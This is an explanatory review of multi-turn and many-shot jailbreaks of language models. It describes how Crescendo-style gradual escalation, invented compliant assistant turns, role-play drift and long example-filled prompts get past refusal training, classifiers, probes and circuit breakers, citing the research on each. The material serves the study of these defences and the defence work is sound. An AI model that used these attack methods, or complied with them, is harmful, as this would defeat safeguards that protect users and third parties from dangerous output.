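# Multi-turn and many-shot jailbreaks, and why checks on single requests miss them

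## What a jailbreak is and how requests are checked

A jailbreak is an input, or a series of inputs, that gets a language model to produce something its developer trained it to refuse, such as instructions for making a weapon. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document published with the model, describes jailbreaks as adversarial prompts designed to get around refusal training and elicit harmful assistance. Many jailbreaks fit in a single short message, but others take up a whole conversation or one prompt many pages long. A safety check that looks at messages one at a time may find little wrong with any message in these longer jailbreaks, partly because of how a conversation reaches the model and partly because of what the checks receive.

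### How a conversation reaches the model

A language model takes in text and computes how probable each possible next token is. A token is a word or a piece of a word. Software picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again, until the reply is complete. A chat model does the same with a transcript in which markers separate the user's messages from the assistant's. Each message from either side is a turn. The model's context is all the text it processes before it writes its next reply. OpenAI's developer documentation defines the context window as the maximum number of tokens in a single request, counting both input and output.

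The model keeps no memory of the conversation between replies. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, the guide for programmers who build on the company's Claude models, calls the interface stateless, which means that the caller sends the full history every time. When a user writes a third message, the request contains five messages, three from the user and two earlier replies from the model. Anthropic and OpenAI now also offer to store the conversation on their own servers, so that the caller sends only the new message. The model still works from the earlier text, and OpenAI still bills every earlier token as input.

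The reply depends on the entire transcript, so a request that the model would refuse as an opening message may get an answer as the tenth. Anthropic tells developers that they can write earlier assistant turns themselves instead of using Claude's own replies. This has ordinary uses, such as showing the model what format an answer should take, but it also allows a transcript to show the assistant complying with requests it never received.

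### Refusal training

Developers teach a model to decline harmful requests after it has learned to predict text. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe how OpenAI does this in two stages. In the supervised stage, a reasoning model receives a prompt and the written safety policy, reasons about the policy and answers. A second model removes the unsafe answers. The rest become training examples, with the policy text removed from the prompt, so that the new model learns to apply the policy without seeing it. In the reinforcement learning stage, the model writes its own answers and a reward signal scores them. Under the older approach, the reward depended on whether the model had correctly refused, and so mostly on how suspicious the prompt looked.

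Yuan and colleagues showed the weakness of that approach with two prompts to o3, an OpenAI model trained on refusals. Both asked for the same technical figures about setting off pyrotechnics from a distance. The model fully answered the prompt that read like an engineering exercise and flatly refused the one with slightly more suspicious wording. For GPT-5, OpenAI based the reward on the answer instead of the request. Graders give each answer a safety score *s* and a helpfulness score *h*, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is *h* × *s*, so a plainly unsafe answer gets no reward however helpful it is. In a controlled comparison, this made the model safer on dual-use prompts, which have both legitimate and harmful applications, and about equally safe on openly malicious ones. In principle it should also help against drawn-out attacks, since hiding intent helps an attacker less when training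 penalises the dangerous answer itself.

Refusals have become harder to get around. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cybersecurity jailbreak tests, against 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. That set may resemble the fixed jailbreak prompts in the system card, which attacker models wrote to defeat earlier GPT models. If so, part of the gap comes from testing with prompts designed to beat older models. GPT-6 Astra still failed to refuse about one request in twelve, and developers do not rely on refusals alone.

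### Classifiers and probes around the model

Most of the additional checks are classifiers, which are models that score how likely a text is to be harmful. An input classifier scores the user's prompt before the model answers, and an output classifier scores the reply while the model is generating it. Anthropic's earlier system, Constitutional Classifiers, used one of each. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) explains how attackers got past both. An output classifier that receives only the reply lacks the context needed to interpret it. If the user has arranged for innocuous words to stand for dangerous ones, the reply looks innocuous.

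Anthropic's remedy was an exchange classifier, which scores the reply together with the conversation that led to it. The company then offered bounties to people who could break either system. It counted a vulnerability as serious if one attack drew substantial answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. Testers found 13 serious vulnerabilities in about 695,000 queries against the older pair of classifiers and 2 in about 226,000 against the exchange classifier. The second rate is less than half the first, but two is a small number to base a ratio on, and the two systems protected different Claude models. Cunningham and colleagues doubt that the difference in models matters much.

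A probe is a kind of classifier that needs less computation. While a language model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers, called activations, for every token. A probe takes these numbers as its input in place of the text. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability. Because the model has to compute its activations anyway, a probe adds very little computation. For an open model with 27 billion parameters, Cunningham and colleagues put the addition at roughly 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for running a separate small classifier. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) developed probes at Google DeepMind to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, they report that existing probe designs trained on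 short prompts performed badly on long ones.

Developers usually run a check that needs little compute on everything and a more compute-intensive check on a few cases, which is called a cascade. In Anthropic's production system, a linear probe monitors every exchange and passes about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier. OpenAI uses fast classifiers to pick out content about biology or cybersecurity, and a specially trained reasoning model then decides whether to block it. In higher-risk settings, classifiers on the model's activations can also pause a reply partway through while a separate check runs. Outside the conversation, OpenAI reviews accounts whose activity crosses certain risk thresholds.

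For attacks spread over a conversation, the kind of classifier matters less than what the operator feeds into it. The same classifier is a per-request check if it receives only the newest message, and a conversation-level detector if it also receives the preceding turns. Supplying those turns can be difficult. For example, an OpenAI monitor that watches AI agents for unauthorised actions receives some requests from outside programs without a conversation identifier. It still checks these requests, but it cannot join them into one trajectory.

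### Thresholds, false alarms and success rates

A detector flags every input that scores above a threshold. Suppose it gives nine inputs scores between 0 and 1. Five are harmless and score 0.05, 0.10, 0.20, 0.30 and 0.60. Four are attacks, each with a different harmful goal, and score 0.25, 0.55, 0.70 and 0.90. With the threshold at 0.5, the detector flags three of the four attacks and one of the five harmless inputs. Its false positive rate, the share of harmless inputs that it flags, is 20%. Raising the threshold to 0.65 removes the false alarm, but the detector then catches only two attacks.

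Researchers often use the AUC (also written AUROC) to compare detectors without choosing a threshold. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless input. The nine inputs above form 4 × 5 = 20 pairs of one attack and one harmless input. The attack scores higher in 17 of them, so the AUC is 17/20 = 0.85. A detector that guesses at random gets 0.5, and one that separates the two groups perfectly gets 1.

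The attack success rate is the share of harmful goals for which the attacker obtained the harmful output. If the model, with no detector, gives harmful answers to the attacks that scored 0.25 and 0.70 and refuses the other two, the success rate is 50%. A detector with a threshold of 0.5 blocks the attack that scored 0.70, which lowers the rate to 25%.

A judge, either a person or another model, decides which answers count as harmful. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) warns that a judge's errors can differ between attack methods. Some methods confuse the model into making up an answer, and common judges tend to count these made-up answers as successes, which inflates the measured success rate of those methods. Results also depend on the number of attempts. In OpenAI's multi-turn tests, the model passes at *n* attempts only if it withstands all *n*, a much harder standard than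 the average over single attempts.

In a real service the false positive rate has to be far below 20%. Cunningham and colleagues set the thresholds in their main comparisons so that a classifier flagged 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of conversations with chatbots. In a month-long trial on live traffic, their production system flagged 0.05% of queries, compared with 0.38% in an earlier paper on Constitutional Classifiers. The fairer comparison is probably with their own later version of the old design, which flagged 0.073%. These are all shares of total traffic, so they include any real attacks the systems caught. Such strict limits also call for caution about the AUC, because a detector can rank most pairs correctly and still miss many attacks when its operator allows only one false alarm in a thousand.

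### Three forms of attack

Gradual escalation moves from harmless questions to a harmful result in small steps. *Crescendo* (Russinovich and Salem, 2025), which describes an attack of the same name, stresses that each step is benign on its own. A many-shot jailbreak is a long prompt filled with invented exchanges in which an assistant complies with requests it should refuse. *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (Hu, Salih and colleagues, 2026) says that the accumulated examples bias the model toward compliance. In role-play drift, the model shifts over the course of a conversation from its trained assistant character toward another one, which may answer requests the assistant would have declined.

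These attacks get past checks in different ways. Escalation spreads the intent over many messages so that no single one contains enough of it to flag. OpenAI has built tests around the same difficulty in conversations about self-harm and violence, where the whole conversation can reveal what the user intends but typically no single message does. In role-play, the harmful request may be just the next line of a long-running story. A many-shot jailbreak, by contrast, can arrive as one long message, because the invented exchanges are only text, and a per-request check then receives the entire attack. If that check fails, the cause is something other than missing history, such as a classifier that cuts long messages short or averages a small amount of harmful text with a lot of harmless text.

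### When a conversation evades per-request recognition

Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026), in *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, give a formal definition of the case in which the history is what matters. Write a conversation as *S* = (*t*₁, …, *t*ₙ), where each *t*ᵢ is a user's message together with the model's reply. Let *y*(*S*) equal 1 if the conversation as a whole violates the safety policy and 0 if it does not. Let *g*(*t*ᵢ) be a risk score computed from *t*ᵢ alone, with threshold τ, and let *G* be a score that may also use everything before *t*ᵢ, with its own threshold θ. The conversation evades per-request recognition if

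- *y*(*S*) = 1,
- maxᵢ *g*(*t*ᵢ) < τ, and
- maxᵢ *G*(*t*ᵢ | *t*₁, …, *t*ᵢ₋₁) ≥ θ for some function *G*.

That is, the conversation is harmful as a whole, its most suspicious single turn still scores below the threshold, and some function of the full history would have crossed its own. Take four turns that score 0.10, 0.20, 0.30 and 0.35 on their own, with τ at 0.5. None triggers a flag. If a score based on the history runs 0.10, 0.25, 0.55 and 0.80, with θ at 0.6, it raises the alarm at the fourth turn. (Hu and colleagues count every message as a separate turn; the definition works either way.)

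Evasion in this sense depends on the particular check. Lowering τ to 0.3 would let the per-request check catch the example, but it would also cause more false alarms elsewhere. The condition on *G* is weak on its own, because a function that returns 1 for every conversation would satisfy it. It is useful in practice only if *G* also stays below θ on nearly all harmless conversations.

The meaning of the label *y* also varies between datasets. Hu and colleagues point out that some datasets mark a conversation as a jailbreak when the user merely tries, and others only when the assistant produces the forbidden content. A long attack that ends in a refusal is therefore positive in one dataset and negative in another, so a detector's results on the two measure different things.

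A many-shot jailbreak sent as a single message is a borderline case under the definition. It has no earlier turns, so *g* and *G* receive identical text. A better function may still recognise the attack where *g* fails, but the improvement has to come from how it processes a long input.

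## Conversations that escalate gradually

Gradual escalation is the clearest case of a conversation that gets past checks on single requests. The best-known version is Crescendo, which Russinovich, Salem and Eldan described in *Great, Now Write an Article About That* (2024). Other researchers have since used it to study how a long, innocuous history affects a model internally, and why a defence that blocked nearly all single-prompt attacks in its own tests stopped so few Crescendo attacks.

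### The shape of the conversation

In a Crescendo conversation, the user wants something that the model would refuse if asked for it outright. The user starts with a general question about the subject, which the model answers normally. Over the next few turns, the user asks the model to expand on or rework parts of its answers, and each request goes only slightly beyond the last reply. The final message is often short and refers to what the model has just written, so the user may never state the goal.

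In a gradually escalating conversation, the opening exchange is harmless, each later user message builds on the model's previous reply, and the forbidden content appears in the model's last reply. The user does not have to supply any harmful text, because the model writes all of it.

Each message depends on the reply before it, so nobody can write the whole attack in advance. Russinovich and colleagues automated the attack with a second language model that reads each reply and writes the next message. If the target refused, their program deleted the refused message and tried another, so the refusal did not stay in the context. They also took messages that had succeeded against one model and replayed them against others. For some goals the replayed attack still succeeded at least 90% of the time, and for others it almost never did, perhaps because some of the messages referred to text that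 the new model had not written. Because the messages depend on earlier replies, it is also hard to build a fixed test set for these attacks.

In the original experiments, the researchers worked by hand and made up to four attempts per task. They succeeded in 69 of 70 combinations of task and system. The systems included GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3, and companies have since replaced all of these models.

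### What the earlier turns contribute

To find out whether the early, harmless turns were necessary, Russinovich and colleagues separated a short conversation into its individual requests. The goal was a mild one, to get Llama 2 (70 billion parameters) to write a paragraph containing a particular swear word. They asked about swearing in general (request A), then about the word (request B), then for a paragraph using "it" (request C). In a variant of C, they named the word instead. They estimated compliance from the probability that the model's reply would begin with "Sure" rather than the "I" of a typical refusal.

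| Requests in the conversation | Compliance with the last request |
|---|---|
| B alone | 36.2% |
| A, then B | 99.99% |
| B, then C | 17.3% |
| A, B, then C | 99.9% |
| A, B, then C with the word named | below 1% |

Leaving out the most innocent request cut compliance two steps later from 99.9% to 17.3%. In the last row, the history and the user's goal are the same as in the row above, but stating the goal openly was enough to bring the refusal back. These results come from one model and one mild task, and the first word of a reply is only a rough sign of what follows.

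The researchers then added the model's previous reply to the context one sentence at a time. The probability of compliance rose with each addition, except where a sentence noted that the word was controversial. It still climbed to 100% when they removed the most influential sentence. Russinovich and Salem conclude that the cumulative effect of the conversation, rather than any single sentence, causes the jailbreak.

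A longer conversation also gives the attacker more attempts, which could explain part of the success. Li, Wulianghai and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of extra attempts from that of gradual escalation in *SoK*, a survey of multi-turn jailbreaks that includes its own experiments. They put the same harmful requests to four models in three ways: directly, repeatedly with minor rewording after each refusal, and at the end of a conversation that had started with safe, related topics. The success rates were 12%, 18% and 71% on GPT-4o, and 5%, 9% and 44% on Llama 3.3 70B, the most resistant of the four. The repeated and escalating conversations were of comparable length, so length alone does not explain the difference. However, the repeated conversations presumably contained the model's earlier refusals, which may have made further refusals more likely. If so, the comparison somewhat overstates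 the effect of gradual escalation.

### Consistency or missing context

One explanation comes from social psychology. People who have agreed to a small request are more likely to agree to a larger one later, which is known as the foot-in-the-door effect. A common account is that people try to act consistently with what they have already done. Russinovich and colleagues compare gradual escalation to this effect, and a language model trained on human writing could plausibly have learned the same pattern.

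Newer models do show something like it. Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026), in *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, asked Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash for help with making regulated drugs and chemicals. Average compliance was 47% when the request came alone and 83% when the model had first answered an easier, related request. The experiment covered 18,000 conversations, with the models' reasoning switched on. But the first exchange added closely related technical material to the context as well as a record of the model complying. Since the comparison group had no earlier exchange, the result does not show which of the two raised compliance.

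In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, Jordan (2026) reports evidence against the simplest version of the consistency account, in which any earlier "yes" makes later compliance more likely. Jordan asked nine models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google for a negative opinion about some class of institutions, either alone or after they had answered a neutral factual question on the same topic. Answering the neutral question first lowered compliance on all nine, by between 3.7 and 34.5 percentage points. The two studies are compatible if the effect depends on the content of the earlier answer, since Meincke and colleagues began with a milder request of the same kind and Jordan began with a different kind of request. Jordan asked for opinions, though, and models may respond differently to requests for dangerous instructions.

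An earlier refusal also affected the models differently. Claude Opus 5 complied with a request 29.3% of the time when asked directly and 65.8% of the time after refusing a larger version of it. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the rate fell from 24.7% to 1.7%. A general tendency to repeat the previous decision would explain Gemini's result but not Claude's.

The other explanation is that the conversation lacks the context that normally leads to a refusal. Nothing in it presents the task as harmful, so the model treats each request as a continuation of an ordinary discussion. This fits the swear word experiment, where naming the word restored the refusal while the history stayed the same. A failed defence offers a more direct test of this explanation.

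### Circuit breakers

In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) proposed circuit breaking, a defence that changes the model so that the internal states that produce a harmful answer no longer lead to a usable one. It acts on those states whatever the prompt looked like.

Training starts with two copies of a model. One stays frozen and the other learns. The developers prepare one set of harmful texts and another set of texts on which the model should behave as before, such as ordinary conversations and correct refusals. For a text *x*, let *a*(*x*) be the activations of the frozen copy and *b*(*x*) those of the learning copy. Training minimises a weighted sum of two quantities:

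- on harmful texts, max(0, cos(*a*(*x*), *b*(*x*)))
- on the other texts, the distance ‖*a*(*x*) − *b*(*x*)‖

The cosine measures how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction. It is 1 for (3, 4) and (6, 8), and 0 for (3, 4) and (4, −3), which are at right angles. Training pushes the cosine to zero on harmful texts, which moves the learning copy away from the state in which the original model would have continued the harmful answer. The second quantity keeps everything else close to the original. When the finished model starts to write something harmful, its output tends to turn into a refusal or nonsense.

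Zou and colleagues found that circuit breaking reduced the average success rate on Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 38.1% to 3.8%. The average covers plain harmful requests and nine kinds of attack that the training had not targeted. *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (Schwinn, 2024) soon showed that the robustness was overestimated for attackers who can manipulate the model's numerical inputs directly. Zou and colleagues limited their claim to single-turn conversations.

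In *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025) ran automated Crescendo attacks against the same two versions of the model. They made 20 attempts at each of ten harmful goals, with up to ten turns and ten withdrawn messages per attempt. The attacks succeeded 64.2% of the time against the original model and 54.2% of the time against the version with circuit breakers.

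The 54.2% and 3.8% figures are not directly comparable because the two studies used different goals and different judges. Success rates also depend on how many turns and retries an attack is allowed, as *MT-JailBench* (2026) points out for multi-turn attacks in general. It is safer to compare each defended model with its own undefended version. On that comparison, circuit breakers removed about 90% of the successes in the single-turn tests but only about 16% in the Crescendo tests.

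The results for individual goals are much less certain. Success against the defended model ranged from 7.1% to 94.4%, and for one goal it was higher with circuit breakers than without. With 20 attempts per goal, every rate should be a multiple of 5%, but many are not, so some attempts were evidently left out of the count. Bullwinkel and colleagues also found that their automated judge did not always apply their definition of success, so for the detailed analysis they carried out five attacks by hand and checked the outcomes themselves.

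### Reading the same reply with more or less history

Zou and colleagues expected circuit breakers to work against any attack because they thought the internal representation behind a harmful output does not depend on how the attacker elicits the output. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested whether this holds for multi-turn attacks.

They took the final, harmful reply *r*ₙ from each of the five conversations and had the model process it again with different amounts of history. Let *k* be the number of most recent exchanges in the input. With *k* = 1, the model receives only the last request and the reply. With *k* = 2 it also receives the exchange before that, and with *k* = *n* the whole conversation:

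*x*ₖ = *p*ₙ₋ₖ₊₁, *r*ₙ₋ₖ₊₁, …, *p*ₙ, *r*ₙ

A probe then labels every token of *r*ₙ as harmful or benign from the model's activations. The quantity of interest is the harmful share,

*H*(*k*) = (tokens of *r*ₙ labelled harmful) / (all tokens of *r*ₙ).

Suppose the reply has 200 tokens. If the probe labels 150 of them harmful with *k* = 1 and 40 with *k* = 4, the harmful share falls from 75% to 20%. The reply is identical each time, so any change in *H*(*k*) must come from the text before the reply.

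The probes were small neural networks, somewhat more flexible than a linear probe. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained one for each version of the model, using 2,400 harmful and 2,400 benign single exchanges from datasets that Zou and colleagues had prepared. On held-out data from the same source, the probes labelled 99.7% of tokens correctly for the original model and 99.9% for the one with circuit breakers. These figures may be slightly too high, because the paper describes splitting the data randomly by token, which could put tokens from one reply in both the training and the test data.

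In both versions of the model, the harmful share tended to fall as the history grew. The sharpest drop usually came between *k* = 1 and *k* = 2, when the model received just one earlier exchange. The exception was a conversation about modifying a firearm, and Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that its subject may not be covered by the harmful examples in the training data. With the complete history, the activations for the harmful replies were closer to those for benign text than to those for harmful text.

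This would explain why the defence was weak. The circuit breakers were trained to act on the internal states that accompany harmful text in short, isolated examples. After a long innocuous conversation, the same text produces different states, which the circuit breakers are less likely to act on.

But the probes may be measuring something other than harmfulness, as Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge. Some of the benign training examples came from a collection of instructional chats, and adding turns makes the input longer and more like an ordinary chat, so a probe could be responding to that resemblance. The study did not test the same reply after an unrelated conversation of the same length, which would have helped to separate the two possibilities. Whatever the reason, a probe that is almost perfect on single exchanges labels the same harmful words differently when they follow earlier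 turns, and a safety system built on such a probe would have the same problem.

### Turn structure, earlier replies and harmful wording

The division into turns, the model's earlier replies and the user's wording could each be responsible for the effect of a conversation's history. Bullwinkel and colleagues changed these one at a time and remeasured the harmful share of the final reply.

To test whether the division into turns matters, the researchers pasted the whole history into one user message, without the markers that identify the assistant's replies. The results were nearly identical. When the model generated a new answer to the pasted history, the jailbreak still worked for four of the five conversations. The model therefore does not seem to give its earlier replies special weight because they are marked as its own. This is evidence against the consistency explanation, at least the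 version in which the model complies because it has already committed itself. It does not rule out the explanation entirely, since a pasted dialogue may still read as one in which somebody has been answering questions helpfully. Pasting the history also does not give attackers a shortcut, because somebody first has to produce the replies.

The researchers masked the model's earlier replies so that it could not draw on their content while processing the final one. In some conversations the harmful share went up, which means that the model's own words had been making the final reply look more benign. In others it barely changed, so the user's messages probably had most of the influence there. With only five conversations, it is hard to say what distinguishes the two groups.

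Finally, Bullwinkel and colleagues replaced the history with a single blunt request for the harmful content and kept the reply unchanged. The harmful share rose considerably in every case, which they take as support for the missing-context explanation. They suggest, only as a possibility, that the model stays in a benign region of its internal space and complies because no prompt contains anything explicitly harmful. By the last turn, it would have all the information it needs for the harmful answer and would still represent that answer as benign.

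However, the absence of harmful wording cannot fully explain why these attacks succeed. With *k* = 1, the model receives a final request as innocuous as in the full conversation, yet the harmful share is usually much higher than with *k* = 2. The earlier exchanges must therefore contribute too, most likely by providing a subject and a purpose that make the final reply look like part of a legitimate discussion. If that is right, telling the model to be careful at each turn should help only partly. When Russinovich and colleagues added ethical reminders to every user message in 2024, the attack's success against GPT-4 fell for some of the harder goals and hardly changed for several others.

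### The user's message and the model's reply

All of this evidence about internal states comes from two versions of one small model and from one type of attack. A newer study, *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (Husieva and Alvarez, 2026), examined three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, under Crescendo and two other multi-turn attacks. It found what looks like the opposite, that harmful conversations become easier to tell apart from benign ones as the turns accumulate.

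They read the model's activations at the end of the user's message, before the model starts to reply. They subtracted the average activations for benign conversations from the average for harmful ones to get a direction in the model's internal space. A conversation scores higher the further its activations lie along that direction. The AUC of these scores was lowest in the early turns and substantially higher in the middle and late ones. It was generally highest with the full history. Merging the history into a single message usually lowered the AUC, whereas the same change made almost no difference to the replies that Bullwinkel and colleagues examined.

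The two findings can both be true. Bullwinkel and colleagues asked whether a probe trained on single exchanges recognises a harmful *reply*, while Husieva and Alvarez got their best results by computing directions from multi-turn conversations and applying them to the *request*. The model's activations may well encode that a conversation has turned harmful, but in a form that a probe trained on single exchanges does not detect. Husieva and Alvarez also mention a simpler explanation for the rising scores, which is that later messages may express the harmful intent more openly. The scores may also partly reflect the topic, because some of the benign test conversations started from questions far from any harmful subject, such as where a tourist attraction is.

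Husieva and Alvarez computed a second direction from the difference in the model's activations between successful and failed attacks, as a stand-in for refusal. It was only weakly aligned with the direction for harmfulness, so they infer that a model can represent a conversation as harmful and still not refuse. This modifies the missing-context explanation, because the innocuous history may leave the harm detectable but fail to trigger the process that normally produces a refusal. Their evidence is correlational, so it cannot establish that this happens. A stronger test, which they leave to future work, would change the activations during a conversation and check whether the model then refuses.

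## Long prompts filled with examples of compliance

A many-shot jailbreak is full of harmful text from the start, unlike a conversation that escalates gradually. It contains dozens or hundreds of invented exchanges, followed by a request that the model would refuse if it were sent alone. The attack relies on in-context learning, a useful ability that developers want to keep.

### In-context learning

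If a prompt lists English words with their French translations and ends with another English word, a language model will usually supply the French. It does this without being told to translate and without any change to its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Picking up a task from the text of the prompt is called in-context learning. Researchers call each example a shot, and models usually get better at a task with more shots.

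Prompts with hundreds of examples became practical only when context windows grew. Anthropic's plain-language account of its research, *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), puts the typical window at the start of 2023 at about 4,000 tokens, the length of a long essay. By April 2024, some models accepted a million tokens or more.

### The original experiments

Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024), in *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, tested how far harmful examples could override safety training. They looked at three behaviours: helping with malicious requests, answering yes/no questions as a malevolent personality would, and insulting users who had asked something ordinary. The attack never worked on Anthropic's Claude 2.0 with 5 examples but worked consistently with 256. On the personality questions, about 128 examples were enough for the attack to work on all five of the 2023 models they compared, which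 came from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Mistral. The share of harmful replies to malicious requests was still rising when the prompts reached nearly 70,000 tokens.

The examples did not have to share a subject with the final request. When the request concerned deception, examples from a mixture of other harmful categories worked about as well as examples of deception, but examples that were all about discrimination failed. The model therefore seems to learn a general pattern from the prompt, roughly that the assistant answers whatever people ask, and to generalise less from a narrow set of examples.

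### The power law

To see how the effect grows, Anil and colleagues measured the probability that the model would produce a particular harmful reply. Let *P*(*n*) be that probability after *n* examples. Averaged over many requests, the results followed

−log *P*(*n*) ≈ *C* · *n*^(−α) + *K*

The left side is 0 when the harmful reply is certain and grows as the reply becomes less likely. *C* reflects how unlikely the reply is when there are few examples, α determines how quickly further examples make it more likely, and *K* is the part that remains however many examples the prompt contains. If *K* is 0, taking logarithms again gives log(−log *P*) = log *C* − α log *n*, which is a straight line on a chart with logarithmic axes. Changing α tilts the line, while changing *C* moves it up or down, so Anil and colleagues call *C* the intercept.

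These figures are invented to show what each quantity does. With *C* = 8, α = 0.5 and *K* = 0, −log *P* is 8/√4 = 4 after 4 examples, so *P* is e⁻⁴, or about 2%. After 64 examples, −log *P* is 8/√64 = 1, so *P* is e⁻¹, or about 37%. The other columns use a different *C* or α.

| Examples (*n*) | *C* = 8, α = 0.5 | *C* = 16, α = 0.5 | *C* = 8, α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2% | 0.03% | 0.1% |
| 16 | 14% | 2% | 0.2% |
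| 64 | 37% | 14% | 0.5% |
| 256 | 61% | 37% | 1% |
| 1,024 | 78% | 61% | 2% |

Doubling *C* only quadruples the number of examples the attacker needs, because 16/√(4*n*) equals 8/√*n*. With 1,024 examples instead of 256, the probability is back at 61%. Lowering α to 0.1 protects the model far better, since reaching 61% would then take about a trillion examples. Raising *K* to 3 would also work, because no number of examples could then push the probability above 5%.

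### Why training delayed the attack

Ordinary safety training mostly changed *C* and left α about the same. Anil and colleagues followed models through supervised training and reinforcement learning. Harmful replies became less likely when the prompt contained few examples, but each further example raised their probability about as quickly as before training.

The researchers then trained models specifically against the attack, using prompts with up to ten harmful examples followed by a harmless reply, and tested them on prompts with up to 30 examples. The exponent again hardly changed with either supervised training or reinforcement learning. In Anthropic's summary, this kind of training "merely delayed" the jailbreak.

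A defense that only increases the number of examples an attack needs may be enough if the context window is too short to hold them. But context windows have grown, and combining the examples with another jailbreak made harmful replies more likely at every prompt length tested, so attackers needed fewer examples. Developers could cap the length of prompts, but that would also prevent legitimate uses of long ones.

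The law describes the probability of particular replies, not the attack success rate. A written answer runs to many tokens, so the probability of its exact wording is tiny even when the model is certain to comply in some form. In *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, −log *P* fell steadily as they added examples, while the success rate stayed near zero over most of the range. They also point out that text tends to become more predictable to a model as the context gets longer, whatever the text is about. A falling −log *P* is therefore weak evidence that an attack is close to succeeding.

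### Harmless tasks and larger models

Anil and colleagues found the same kind of power law on six harmless question-answering tests covering areas such as logic, trivia and common sense. They take this as evidence that the jailbreak and ordinary in-context learning share a mechanism, though similar curves do not prove it. If the mechanism is shared, it could be hard to remove the jailbreak without damaging in-context learning. The researchers also showed that a simplified mathematical model of attention, the operation that lets a language model draw on earlier tokens, produces such power laws. They left it to later work to test whether real models do so for the same reason.

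Larger models in the Claude 2.0 family also tended to have larger exponents, so they needed fewer examples before they gave harmful replies. Larger models are often better at in-context learning, which would explain this result. Anil and colleagues expected the attack to become more effective as models grew, unless developers found a remedy.

### Examples as evidence

Other formulas fit the data about as well as the power law. Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, compared four of them on seven open models with between 1 and 405 billion parameters, and most of the differences in fit were not statistically significant. One formula treats the model as though it were weighing hypotheses about what kind of text it is continuing. By Bayes' theorem,

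odds after the examples = odds before × how much better one hypothesis explains the examples than the other.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the odds are initially 1 to 1,000 that the transcript shows an assistant that answers everything, and that each harmful example is three times as likely in such a transcript as in any other. The probability that the assistant answers everything is still under 3% after three examples, passes 50% at the seventh, and reaches 98% after ten. It follows an S-shaped curve, rising slowly at first, then rapidly, then levelling off. If safety training made the starting odds a thousand times lower, the probability would pass 50% at the thirteenth example instead of the seventh.

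Arora and colleagues found something close to this when they compared Llama 3.1 8B before and after the training that turned it into a chat assistant. The training lowered the starting probability of harmful behaviour, but the examples could still bring the behaviour back. They do not conclude that language models reason in a Bayesian way, since formulas with no such basis fit equally well.

*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2025) found the S-shaped curve in Llama 3.1 8B and used a similar formula, in which later examples count for less than earlier ones. The formula's predictions for held-out conditions correlated at 0.98 with the model's actual probabilities, and it roughly predicted how many examples would cause the switch. However, the main tests used yes/no questions about personality, chosen partly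 because models pick up the pattern within 128 examples. A request for dangerous instructions might have a much later turning point or none at all.

A newer study, *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting* (2026), avoids the problem that Kim and colleagues raised about probabilities by fitting an S-shaped curve directly to success rates. On prompts outside the fitted data, its predictions were off by an average of about 3 percentage points for text and about 3.5 for prompts with images. The curve seems to summarize how examples add up well, at least for the models and attacks studied.

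### The request as the examples accumulate

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, examined how the examples change a model's activations. They put between 1 and 16 harmful examples before the same harmful request and recorded the activations at the request's last token in two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. With one example, the activations were among those for harmful requests asked on their own. They moved further away with each increase in the number of examples, and with 16 they were among those for benign requests.

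This resembles what Bullwinkel and colleagues found after Crescendo conversations. But missing context cannot fully explain the effect of many-shot prompts, which are full of explicitly harmful text and still move the request toward the benign region. The plots from Chen and colleagues cover only harmful examples, though, so some of the movement could come from prompt length.

Their explanation is that reading the examples works like a brief round of harmful training. Under certain approximations, a set of examples shifts the activations in the same direction as a training step on those examples would, even though the weights stay the same. This fits the general picture of in-context learning, but it does not explain why more examples have a larger effect. In the formula, the shift is an average over the examples, so adding more of the same kind would leave it about the same unless the step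 size also grew.

### Length or content

Kim and colleagues question whether the content of the examples matters much. They took 50 requests that Llama and Qwen models refused when asked directly, and placed each one after other text in prompts of up to 128,000 tokens. The preceding text included harmful exchanges, harmless exchanges, essays, meaningless Latin-like text and a single exchange repeated many times.

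The in-context-learning account and the length account predict different results:

- If the model learns from the examples, harmful exchanges should work much better than harmless ones of equal length, and meaningless text should hardly work at all. The number of examples should matter more than the number of tokens.
- If length itself weakens safety training, the type of filler should matter little, and prompts with the same number of tokens should be about equally effective however many examples they contain.

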